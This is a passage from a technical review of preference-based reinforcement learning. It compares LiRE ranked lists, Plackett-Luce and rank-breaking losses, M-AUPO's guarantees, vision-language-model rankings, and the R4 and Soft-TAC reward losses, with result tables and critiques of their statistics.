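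To test LiRE with wrong labels, Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the teacher's strict preferences and turned ties into strict preferences at the same rate. LiRE lost less performance than independent pairs with the linear score. On Lever Pull, it did better with 30% of the labels wrong than independent pairs did with none wrong. Errors spreading through the list therefore did not cancel its benefit, perhaps because the reward model averages over many segments and five separate lists.

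This test is harder than working with people in one way, because it reverses obvious answers as often as close ones. People mostly confuse similar segments, and a segment that wrongly loses to a similar one usually lands right next to it in the list. The test is easier in another way, because random mistakes tend to average out, while a person who consistently misjudges one kind of behaviour would put the same error into every list.

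Vague answers hurt LiRE more. When Choi and colleagues doubled the tie threshold to 25, LiRE's success rate on Button Press Topdown fell to about that of independent pairs with the linear score. More ties mean fewer groups, so the list contains less information about which segments are better.

### Later reruns

A rerun by another group also suggests that LiRE depends on fine distinctions. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, introduced a method that learns which segments look clearly different and mostly uses those for queries. They ran LiRE's official code with the linear score and 100 labels per list. Their scripted teacher refused to compare segments whose returns differed by less than half the average segment's return. In the LiRE paper, the threshold was about a tenth of a medium-quality segment's return, and the teacher labeled pairs below it as ties. A refusal gives LiRE's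 binary search no information about which half of the list to search next.

The Meta-World results in the table are success rates in percent with 1,000 labels. The last two rows are returns on DeepMind Control tasks, with 500 labels for Cheetah Run and 200 for Walker Walk.

| Task | Independent pairs | OPRL | LiRE | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Close | 0.3 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 29.4 |
| Dial Turn | 14.5 | 57.3 | 46.2 | 77.5 |
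| Drawer Open | 50.5 | 72.7 | 63.5 | 83.5 |
| Handle Pull Side | 79.7 | 83.9 | 52.1 | 95.0 |
| Hammer | 0.1 | 14.8 | 16.2 | 26.8 |
| Peg Insert Side | 9.2 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 24.3 |
| Sweep Into | 23.3 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 68.0 |
| Cheetah Run | 205 | 532 | 554 | 617 |
| Walker Walk | 323 | 646 | 789 | 796 |

LiRE still beat independent pairs on eight of the nine tasks, though the comparison again mixes the effects of the list and the linear score. OPRL, which adds no comparisons by transitivity, beat LiRE on six. When the teacher refused even more pairs, LiRE beat OPRL on five.

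LiRE scored much lower than before on some tasks. On Box Close, its score dropped from 89.1% to 3.6%, even though Mu and colleagues used slightly better recordings and a policy trained on the true reward still reached 94.9%. On Drawer Open, with recordings of the same quality, it dropped from 99.7% to 63.5%. The refusals are a likely cause, but the segments were also twice as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the refusals. The baseline scores also need some caution, because Mu and colleagues report both 14.5% and 57.3% for independent pairs on Dial Turn, apparently for the same setting, and the higher figure is identical to OPRL's.

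Another rerun suggests that the original baseline was somewhat weak. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) trained their own version of the independent-pairs baseline on the LiRE recordings, with the same segment length and tie threshold. With 500 labels, it averaged 49.2% over the eight tasks, compared with 40.4% in the LiRE paper, which removes about a quarter of LiRE's published lead. On Box Close, it reached 29.1% instead of 10.3%.

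Kang and Oh left LiRE out of their comparison. Their method, which trains the policy against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its value, averaged 53.9%, below LiRE's published 74.8%. They say their method works with any way of learning the reward, so it could use LiRE's lists.

Transitivity adds almost nothing when there are very few labels. Without ties, ten labels rank about five segments, and five segments have only ten comparisons between them. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from ten labelled pairs. They use a pretrained video model to match unlabelled clips with labelled ones, and infer which clip in each unlabelled pair a person would prefer. This turns ten labels into 10,000 training pairs for locomotion tasks and 50,000 for Meta-World, and they report better results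 than earlier offline methods when labels are scarce. Their extra comparisons can cover clips that nobody has judged, whereas LiRE can rank a clip only if it has appeared in at least one question.

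## Ranking several trajectories in one query

LiRE sorts segments through a series of pairwise questions. A program can instead show a person K segments at once and ask for the whole order, so a single query about five segments yields ten comparisons. The number of queries understates the person's effort, because they still have to work out the order. In the earlier example, LiRE needed 24 answers to sort ten segments, and someone who ranks the same ten on one screen may make a similar number of unrecorded decisions. The value of a longer query therefore depends on how much the reward model learns from the ranking and how much effort the ranking takes.

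### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of the K segments, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

$$P(A_1\succ A_2\succ\dots\succ A_K)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\exp\hat R(A_i)}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}\exp\hat R(A_j)}.$$

With two segments, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three segments A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0. The person picks A first with probability 0.665, then prefers B to C with probability 0.731, so the correct order has probability 0.486.

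T-REX and LiRE instead use rank breaking, which trains on each pair in the ranking with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. This amounts to multiplying the three pairwise probabilities, which gives 0.471 for the correct order.

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Product of the three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
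| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Total | 1 | 0.873 |

The products sum to 0.873, so they aren't a probability distribution over rankings. The remaining 0.127 is the probability that three independent answers form one of the two possible cycles.

Rank breaking doesn't bias the result. Under Plackett-Luce, A ranks above B in 73.1% of rankings, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and the other two pairs also match that model's predictions. With enough rankings, rank breaking therefore yields the same returns. Its weakness is that it treats the pairs from one ranking as independent evidence, although they depend on each other.

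The two losses also weight the segments differently. For a ranking of ten segments, the pushes at the start of training are as follows.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank breaking | +4.5 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| Plackett-Luce | +0.90 | +0.79 | +0.66 | +0.52 | +0.35 | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.43 | −0.93 | −1.93 |

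Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the difference in the gradient's overall size, but not for the difference in how it is distributed across the ranking. Plackett-Luce pushes the worst segment down about twice as hard as it pushes the best one up, because the worst segment was available at every choice and was passed over each time. A careless answer at the bottom of the ranking therefore does more damage than one at the top. On LiRE's lists, the pairwise loss did better than a Plackett-Luce loss on most tasks. A third option is a loss based on how well two rankings agree.

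### What a ranking is worth

OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, a language model tuned to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people ranked four to nine responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine responses, each one appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so a single pass trains on it eight times. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved the problem. The comparisons implied by SeqRank and LiRE also share segments, so shuffling them could cause similar overfitting.

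Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the Plackett-Luce loss, which uses the whole ranking, with a loss that splits the ranking into pairs. They assume that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Both losses then recover the true weights as the number of rankings grows, but the Plackett-Luce estimate varies less from sample to sample. In a simulation with three features and up to 500 rankings, it had the smaller error for rankings of four items and of nine items, and the gap was wider for nine.

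How much better Plackett-Luce is can be calculated for segments with nearly equal returns. A choice among m segments then carries information in proportion to 1 − 1/m, and a ranking of K segments consists of one choice each from K segments, K − 1 segments and so on, down to two. Compared with a single pair, the total is

$$2\left(K-1-\tfrac12-\tfrac13-\dots-\tfrac1K\right).$$

The same calculation for rank breaking gives $3K(K-1)/(2(K+1))$.

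| Segments ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in independent pairs, Plackett-Luce | Worth in independent pairs, rank breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

A ranking of nine trajectories contains 36 pairs but only about as much information as 12 independent comparisons. Rank breaking loses 8% of the information for K = 5, 12.5% for K = 9, and at most 25% for any K. These figures assume that people follow the Plackett-Luce model. An 8% advantage would be hard to detect in reinforcement learning experiments, where results often vary by tens of percentage points between seeds.

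### Why longer rankings had worse guarantees

Until recently, theoretical results showed no benefit from collecting longer rankings. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error of the Plackett-Luce estimate grows in proportion to K², where K is the number of responses ranked, while their bound for rank breaking has no such factor. They suspected that their analysis was too loose, and it must have been, since anyone with a ranking of nine responses could discard seven and keep a pair.

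*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) identifies the same problem in later work, including *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024), whose bound grows with K³. The problem can arise when a proof considers pairs one at a time. When nine similar options compete, a single choice gives little information about any particular pair, and that pair's weight in the loss is only about 1/81. If the proof averages over pairs instead of adding them up, long rankings will wrongly appear less informative.

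The earlier bounds also contain a factor of $e^B$, where B limits the size of the reward weights. For B = 5, this factor is about 148. If returns can be far apart, some answers are almost certain in advance and carry little information, and the earlier proofs allow for every answer being like this.

Lee and colleagues remove this factor from the main term of their bound by splitting the rounds into two groups. In the first group, the reward estimates are still very uncertain, but only a limited number of such rounds can occur. In the second group, the best option and the one the learned policy would choose must have similar true rewards, so comparing them is informative.

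### Choosing what to rank

Lee and colleagues' algorithm, M-AUPO, also chooses which items to rank. In each round, it receives a context, such as a prompt, and selects up to K of N possible items. For a set S of items, the rank-breaking version calculates

$$f(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\{a,b\}\subseteq S}p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})\,u_{ab}.$$

Here $p_{ab}$ is the predicted probability that a beats b, and $u_{ab}$ measures how poorly the previous rankings determine the difference in their rewards. The selection works as follows:

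1. Start with the pair that has the highest value of $f$.
2. Find the item that would raise $f$ the most, and add it unless it would lower $f$.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set has K items or every remaining item would lower $f$.

Swiss InfoGain uses only the first factor, $p(1-p)$. If the model gives every pair a probability of 0.5, adding an item never lowers $f$, so M-AUPO always fills the set. M-AUPO stops early only when the results for the remaining items are too predictable.

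Adding items one at a time also avoids a huge search, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five items out of 100. Thekumparampil and colleagues' method, DopeWolfe, instead checks only a random sample of the possible sets at each step.

After T rounds, the expected gap between the learned policy's reward and the best possible reward is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}},$$

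where d is the number of features and $|S_t|$ is the number of items ranked in round t. If every set has K items, this is $d/\sqrt{KT}$, so ranking eight items instead of two halves the bound.

The main term is the same for both losses, but rank breaking has a smaller remainder and makes the set easier to choose. The Plackett-Luce version of $f$ is an average over all possible rankings, which M-AUPO has to approximate, while it can compute the rank-breaking version exactly. But updating the reward weights takes K times as much computation with rank breaking.

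In simulations with 100 items, 100 contexts and five features, both versions did better with longer rankings. The table shows the remaining gap after 200 rounds, averaged over 20 runs. Best&Ref compares the option with the highest estimated reward to a random one, and the other methods rank five items.

| Method | Plackett-Luce | Rank breaking |
|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Best&Ref (pairs) | 0.14 | 0.13 |
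| Random sets | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Rank breaking performed better than the Plackett-Luce version of M-AUPO. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the approximation that the Plackett-Luce version needs. The result seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding, but they compared the losses on the same rankings, while each version of M-AUPO selects its own.

They also tested the rank-breaking version on two sets of text responses, with another reward model acting as the true reward. Longer rankings helped there too, and M-AUPO beat the same three baselines when ranking three responses. None of these experiments involved trajectories.

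### How far the theory carries over

The main term of the bound depends on K × T, the total number of items shown. Under the bound, 100 rankings of ten clips are therefore no better than 500 pairs, since both involve 1,000 clips. In the earlier calculation, though, a ranking of five is worth about twice as much per clip shown as a pair.

The bound also becomes useful only after a very large number of rankings. With the simulations' values (d = 5, K = 5 and B = 1), and ignoring constants, the main term exceeds the remainder only after about 20 million rankings with rank breaking and trillions with Plackett-Luce. The simulations stopped at 200 rankings, so the proof doesn't explain their results, though they are still good evidence in favor of longer rankings.

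Lee and colleagues also prove that every method has a gap of at least order $d/(K\sqrt T)$, which is a factor of $\sqrt K$ below the upper bound. For nearly equal items, the information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, which suggests that the upper bound is closer to the truth.

A more basic problem is that people may not rank trajectories as the Plackett-Luce model assumes. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows how to exploit the model by ranking copies of the same trajectories. For example, to compare A with B five times, a program could ask for a single ranking of five copies of each. Under Plackett-Luce, the five pairs give five independent answers. But the paper warns that a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently. Someone who misjudges A will probably misjudge every copy. Mistakes may also be related across different but similar clips, and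 a ranking would then give less information than the model predicts.

### Rankings from a vision-language model

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested rankings from a vision-language model, instead of a person, in reinforcement learning. They used three Meta-World tasks and trained each agent for 100,000 steps. After a warm-up, they sent four queries to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, in each of 182 rounds. In each query, they asked the model to rank three, four or five images by progress on the task. They then trained the reward model on the rankings with either the Plackett-Luce loss or rank breaking.

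One of the two pairwise baselines asked the model directly which of two images was better. The other, RL-VLM-F, used two calls per pair, one to describe both images and one to choose between them. All the methods drew their images at random from the agent's past experience. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds, and its last column averages the three tasks.

| Method | Images per query | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press | Average |
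|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
| Plackett-Luce | 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
| Plackett-Luce | 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
| Rank breaking | 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
| Rank breaking | 4 | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
| Rank breaking | 5 | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |
| Direct pairs | 2 | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
| RL-VLM-F | 2 | 92 | 39 | 28 | 53 |
| Oracle baseline | – | 86 | 100 | 88 | 91 |

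Plackett-Luce did better than rank breaking in only three of the nine comparisons that matched task and number of images. Its largest lead was on Button Press with five images, 26% to 7%. Katkuri and colleagues take this to suggest that keeping the whole ranking can help, but the difference is no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.405). With standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction.

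They also stress that on every task, at least one Plackett-Luce ranking size was competitive with the other methods. This comparison gives Plackett-Luce three attempts per task, one for each ranking size, while each pairwise baseline gets one. Even so, its best result on Drawer Open was below both baselines.

The lack of a clear gain from longer rankings is more surprising. With five images per query, a run collected 728 rankings containing 7,280 pairs, while the direct baseline collected 728 pairs. By the earlier calculation, the rankings should have been about as informative as 4,000 independent pairs. The quality of the model's judgements may have limited the results more than their quantity did. The prompt required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle, so the model may have guessed some of the order. RL-VLM-F, by contrast, could discard a pair if the model was unsure.

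The number of queries still mattered on Drawer Open. When each round had one ranking of three images instead of four such rankings, success fell from 74% to 49% for Plackett-Luce and from 83% to 55% for rank breaking. One seed failed completely with both losses. The 182 rankings were equivalent to a little over 400 independent pairs, so it isn't surprising that direct comparison did better, reaching 89% with 728 pairs.

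The choice of images may matter more than the loss. In a small follow-up on Drawer Open, again with one ranking of three images per round, Katkuri and colleagues selected images from different stages of the task. Success rose from 27% to 93% over three seeds, above the 74% Plackett-Luce reached with four times as many random rankings. Three seeds are very few, and they didn't report the same change for the pairwise baselines, which might benefit as much. But the result fits Lee and colleagues' simulations, where well-chosen sets did much better than random ones.

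The experiment used rankings of single images, not trajectories. An image can show how far a drawer is open, so the reward model can learn a score for each image directly. When a person ranks segments, the model also has to learn which steps made one segment better than another. A single image can't show whether a robot walks smoothly or jerks the drawer open. Katkuri and colleagues chose tasks whose completion is easy to see, tried several camera positions and made the robot transparent so that it didn't block the view. Their results therefore provide little evidence about ranking behaviour that unfolds over time.

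### The burden of a long ranking

A reader can look back and forth between several text responses, but video clips have to be played and remembered. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to rank no more than seven options because human memory is limited. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, had people rank sets of robot behaviours and used rank breaking to learn each person's preferences. In an earlier design session, they let people browse up to a hundred behaviours freely, partly because repeatedly rating individual behaviours tires people and reduces their motivation.

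Whether ranking saves time depends on how much of a person's time goes to watching clips rather than deciding between them. Sorting five clips by comparing two at a time takes about seven comparisons. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed, that is 21 to 35 seconds. The ranking is equivalent to 5.4 independent pairs, which would take 16 to 27 seconds. Ranking is therefore faster only if each comparison takes at least a fifth less time when the person has already seen the clips. That seems plausible for five clips, since the person watches five instead of about eleven. It is less plausible for nine, because the person may forget the first clips and have to replay them.

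A vision-language model doesn't get tired, and a ranking takes one call regardless of its length, but the cost of that call rises with the number of images. A five-image query contains two and a half times as many images as a pairwise query, and users pay for the input tokens that images add. A cheaper model may not work at all. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a smaller open model, produced no successful policies in Katkuri and colleagues' preliminary tests.

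A partial ranking is a compromise between a pair and a full ranking. Tang and Feng, in *Beyond Pairwise*, train language models on people's top few choices from a larger set. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) compares full rankings with choosing only the winner, and leaves partial rankings between the two as an open question. For five clips with similar returns, the calculation above makes naming the best clip equivalent to 1.6 independent pairs, naming the best two in order equivalent to 3.1, and the full ranking equivalent to 5.4. Naming only the best clip is easier than ranking all five, but the person still has to watch them all, and makes four comparisons if they work through the clips one by one.

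## Training the reward model on ranks: R4 and Soft-TAC

Plackett-Luce and rank breaking fit the reward model by maximizing the probability of the person's answers. Two methods from 2026 instead score the reward model by how closely its ordering of trajectories matches the person's. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), which learns from ratings. Soft-TAC, by Muslimani and colleagues, learns from pairwise labels.

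### From ratings to an order

In R4, a person watches one trajectory at a time and puts it in a rating class, such as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). Every trajectory in a higher class counts as better than every trajectory in a lower one, but trajectories in the same class are not ranked against each other. A hundred ratings spread evenly over five classes order 4,000 of the 4,950 pairs, or 40 pairs per rating, compared with about 11 per label in LiRE.

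The extra comparisons depend on the person using the scale consistently. If someone becomes stricter halfway through, an early "good" trajectory may be worse than a late "neutral" one, but the ratings still place it above every neutral trajectory. Bewley and colleagues give this drift as a reason to prefer comparisons.

An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), sets fixed boundaries between the rating classes on a scale from 0 to 1, and its loss pulls each trajectory's return towards the middle of its class. With three equal classes, it pulls the return of every neutral trajectory towards 0.5, even one that is nearly good. R4 has no boundaries and lets trajectories in the same class have different returns.

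### Soft ranks and the squared error

R4 trains the reward model as follows:

1. Draw one trajectory at random from each of the n classes.
2. Calculate the return of each under the current reward model, giving later steps slightly less weight.
3. Rank the returns from 0 for the lowest to n−1 for the highest.
4. Take the difference between each trajectory's rank and its class number, and average the squares.

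If $\rho_k$ is the rank of the trajectory drawn from class $k$, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(\rho_k-k)^2.$$

R4 uses soft ranks, which change continuously with the returns. Ordinary ranks don't work here, because a small change in a return usually leaves every rank the same, so the gradient is zero. The soft ranks come from a differentiable sorting algorithm that Blondel and colleagues published in 2020, which has a setting that controls smoothing. At a setting of 1, which Kharyal and colleagues used, returns that are all at least 1 apart get their ordinary ranks. Returns that are closer together get fractional ranks.

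Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a bad trajectory a higher return than a neutral one.

| | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Predicted return | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary rank | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Soft rank | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 |

The loss is (0.7² + 0.7² + 0²)/3, or about 0.33. Its gradient pushes the bad trajectory's return down and the neutral one's up, each with strength 0.47. The good trajectory is already ranked correctly, so it gets no push.

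When the predicted returns are all equal, as they roughly are at the start of training, R4 pushes each one up or down in proportion to its trajectory's distance from the middle of the ranking. For ten classes, the pushes run in equal steps from +0.9 for the best to −0.9 for the worst. Training on all 45 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss gives pushes in the same proportions, so at first R4 updates the reward model in the same direction as rank breaking.

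Later on, R4 stops widening the gap between neighbouring returns once they are 1 apart in the right order, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening it. But R4 also stops correcting returns that are 1 apart in the wrong order. If the predicted returns in the example are 3, 1 and 5, the soft ranks are exactly 1, 0 and 2, and the loss doubles to 0.67 but the gradient is zero. Such mistakes could be common, because a gap of 1 over a 50-step segment is only 0.02 per step. R4 averages the loss over 64 draws per update, so other trajectories can still move the network out of such a mistake, and a penalty on large rewards helps to keep the gaps small.

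### What the guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimizes the loss exactly when it ranks every trajectory above all those in lower classes. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no mistakes, the network can represent the true reward, and the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones. A second theorem allows each soft rank to differ from the ordinary rank by up to about 0.45 with three classes and 0.31 with ten.

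RbRL has no such guarantee, since the true reward may not minimize its loss. But rank breaking shares R4's guarantee, because with error-free ratings, the Bradley-Terry loss on all the implied pairs can approach zero only if the reward model orders every pair correctly.

When ratings contain mistakes, a simplified analysis shows that the loss favours ranks equal to each trajectory's average rating. Despite random mistakes, these ranks still put trajectories in the right order as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average. In a test on balancing a double pendulum, Kharyal and colleagues moved some of the ratings to a neighbouring class. R4 with 80% of the ratings moved did about as well as RbRL with 10% moved.

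### Results with simulated and human ratings

In the best-controlled test of the loss, R4 and RbRL learned from the same ratings of fixed recordings from three simulated robot tasks. R4's agents had a higher average return on all three, including 3,638 against 1,746 on HalfCheetah. With five seeds per method, each task showed a significant difference in either final return or learning speed, but not both.

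The online experiments added three methods that learn from pairs: PEBBLE, which relabels past experience whenever the reward model changes; SURF, which also trains on unlabelled pairs; and QPA, which draws its preference queries from recent behaviour. The table gives average final returns on DeepMind Control tasks.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
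| Walker Stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah Run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped Walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped Run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid Stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 did best on five of the six tasks, often by a large margin. The paper's claims of statistical significance are less reliable. It states that R4 learned significantly faster than every baseline on three tasks, but its detailed statistics support this only for Humanoid Stand. The tests on final returns seem to treat episodes from the same run as independent samples. On Walker Walk, R4 led QPA by 109 points, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. Five independent runs with that spread would give a p-value of around 0.4, but the paper reports 0.005.

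The methods also received different kinds of feedback. One rating and one comparison each counted as one unit of the budget, so a person would have to watch twice as many clips for the pairwise methods. But the simulated rater could use up to 16 classes on Walker Walk and never misclassified a clip. A choice among 16 equally likely classes carries four times as much information as a comparison can. Kharyal and colleagues didn't train a reward model with the standard loss on the pairs implied by the ratings, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain comes from the rank loss and how much from the ratings.

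Eight people also gave ratings, seven for Reacher, in which an arm must reach a target, and six for Hopper. Each person chose their own number of classes, between 4 and 12, and the reward models trained on 100 of their ratings. R4 reached an average return of −27.7 on Reacher and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with −44.6 and 724 for RbRL. The participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but none of them made pairwise comparisons, so the study doesn't show that rating is easier.

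Some people put only one clip in a class. Because R4 draws from every class each time, that clip appears in all 64 draws of an update, while a clip in a class of 30 appears about twice. One careless rating at the top or bottom of the scale could therefore influence training more than many in the middle.

### Kendall's tau and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten segments reverses one of the 45 pairs, which gives a tau of (44 − 1)/45, or about 0.96.

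The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed, applies a version of Kendall's tau to a person's preferences and those implied by a reward function:

$$\mathrm{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts those tied only for the person. TAC uses only the pairs that the person compared, so it doesn't need a complete ranking. Without ties, it is accuracy on a different scale, so a reward function that gets 90% of the pairs right has a TAC of 0.8.

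Muslimani and colleagues first tested TAC as an aid for people who set reward weights by hand. In the Lunar Lander study of 11 practitioners, six were shown the TAC of each set of weights they tried. Their agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the five practitioners in the control group. Three of the six produced rewards that worked almost every time, as did one of the five. The reported p-value of 0.042 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.08. The result is promising, but the groups were so small that different results from a couple of people could have changed it. Those who saw TAC still revised their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers went on to learn the weights automatically.

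### A smooth version of TAC

TAC can't serve as a training loss directly, for the same reason as ordinary ranks: it changes only when a pair switches order. Soft-TAC replaces each pair's contribution with a smooth curve:

$$L=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(A,B,y)}y\,\tanh\!\big(\alpha(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))\big).$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the person chose A, −1 if they chose B and 0 for a tie. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the sensitivity $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. A tie adds nothing to the Soft-TAC sum, whatever the returns are, while cross-entropy uses ties to bring the two returns closer together.

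R4 compares one trajectory from every class jointly, but Soft-TAC still sums over the labelled pairs and adds no implied comparisons. It is also closely related to the standard cross-entropy loss. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, a pair's Soft-TAC loss is exactly twice the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer that the person didn't give, so it can't exceed 2. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer the person gave, so it grows without limit as the model becomes more confidently wrong.

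The difference shows in the gradients. The table gives their magnitude for each segment of a pair, with $\alpha=1$ as in the experiments. A negative lead means the model puts the pair in the wrong order.

| Predicted lead of the preferred segment | −5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Soft-TAC | 0.0002 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |

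When the reward model misjudges a pair by 5, the cross-entropy gradient is about 5,500 times as large as Soft-TAC's. Soft-TAC's small gradient is useful if the label is wrong, but it hardly corrects the reward model if the model is wrong, and we can't tell from the gradient alone which is the case. Like R4, Soft-TAC relies on other pairs to undo a confident mistake.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the benefit with five items whose only feature has the values 0 to 4. Four labels correctly rank the higher value first, and one wrongly ranks 2 above 4. With cross-entropy, the feature's weight stops growing at about 0.5, where the wrong label cancels the effect of the other four. With Soft-TAC, the weight grows to 2.3 by the end of training. But both weights are positive, so both put all five items in the right order.

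### Two theorems and their limits

The first theorem resembles R4's. If the labels are transitive and correct, and some reward function in the model's class agrees with all of them, then the functions with the lowest Soft-TAC loss are exactly those that agree with every label. According to the second theorem, wrong labels don't change which reward function is best, as long as each pair's chance of being mislabeled is below 50%. That chance may differ between pairs. With cross-entropy, wrong labels can change which function is best even under this condition.

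Both theorems hold as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, where the loss just counts the wrongly ordered pairs and gradient descent no longer works. Part of the second theorem does survive at $\alpha=1$. The losses for the two possible answers to a question always add up to 2, so if every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong, the expected loss is

$$(1-2\eta)\,L_{\text{clean}}+2\eta.$$

This is minimized by the same reward function as the loss without mistakes, $L_{\text{clean}}$. But people make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones, and for that case the proof still needs the infinite limit.

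Treating minority answers as mistakes also discards information about how strongly people prefer one segment. Suppose they choose A over B 70% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when A leads by 0.85, which matches those odds. Soft-TAC's expected loss keeps falling as the lead grows, just as it would if everyone had chosen A. Cross-entropy is therefore better suited to data where inconsistent answers reflect a weak preference, while Soft-TAC is better suited to data where the minority answers are wrong.

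### Lunar Lander and Gran Turismo 7

For Lunar Lander, one of the paper's authors labelled 148 pairs of clips, and each loss was used to fit weights for the same eight features. Over ten seeds, agents trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of trials and those trained with cross-entropy in 50%, a difference that isn't significant (p = 0.29 after correction). The learned rewards had almost the same average TAC, 0.84 and 0.83. The environment's default reward had a TAC of 0.62, but agents trained on it landed every time.

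Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 pairs of recorded drives from the racing game Gran Turismo 7, labelled by lap time, to learn only the reward's weight on progress along the track, keeping the other weights fixed. Soft-TAC learned a weight of about 7 and cross-entropy learned 0.5, while the default was 1. Average lap times over six seeds were 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward.

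The improvement is clear, even though the two learned rewards ranked the pairs about equally well. Their TACs were 0.97 and 0.965, so both ordered about 98% of the pairs correctly. Soft-TAC's larger weight made speed count for more relative to the fixed parts of the reward. That weight ranged from 3.9 to 8.2 across seeds with no change in TAC, so the labels didn't determine its size. The paper doesn't include the obvious check of multiplying the cross-entropy weight by about ten and training again.

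A second experiment used 118 pairs to learn weights for overtaking and collisions, once for aggressive driving and once for timid driving. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive agents left the track 7.9 times per race, twice as often as with cross-entropy, and the timid ones had 1.0 collisions instead of 2.5. Soft-TAC produced a better ranking for aggressive driving, with a TAC of 0.77 against about 0.61. But the timid rewards had negative TACs with both losses, meaning they ranked most of the labelled pairs incorrectly, and they still produced timid drivers. For every method, the researchers selected the training checkpoints that best showed the intended style, which probably helped.

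### Four losses on the same people's ratings

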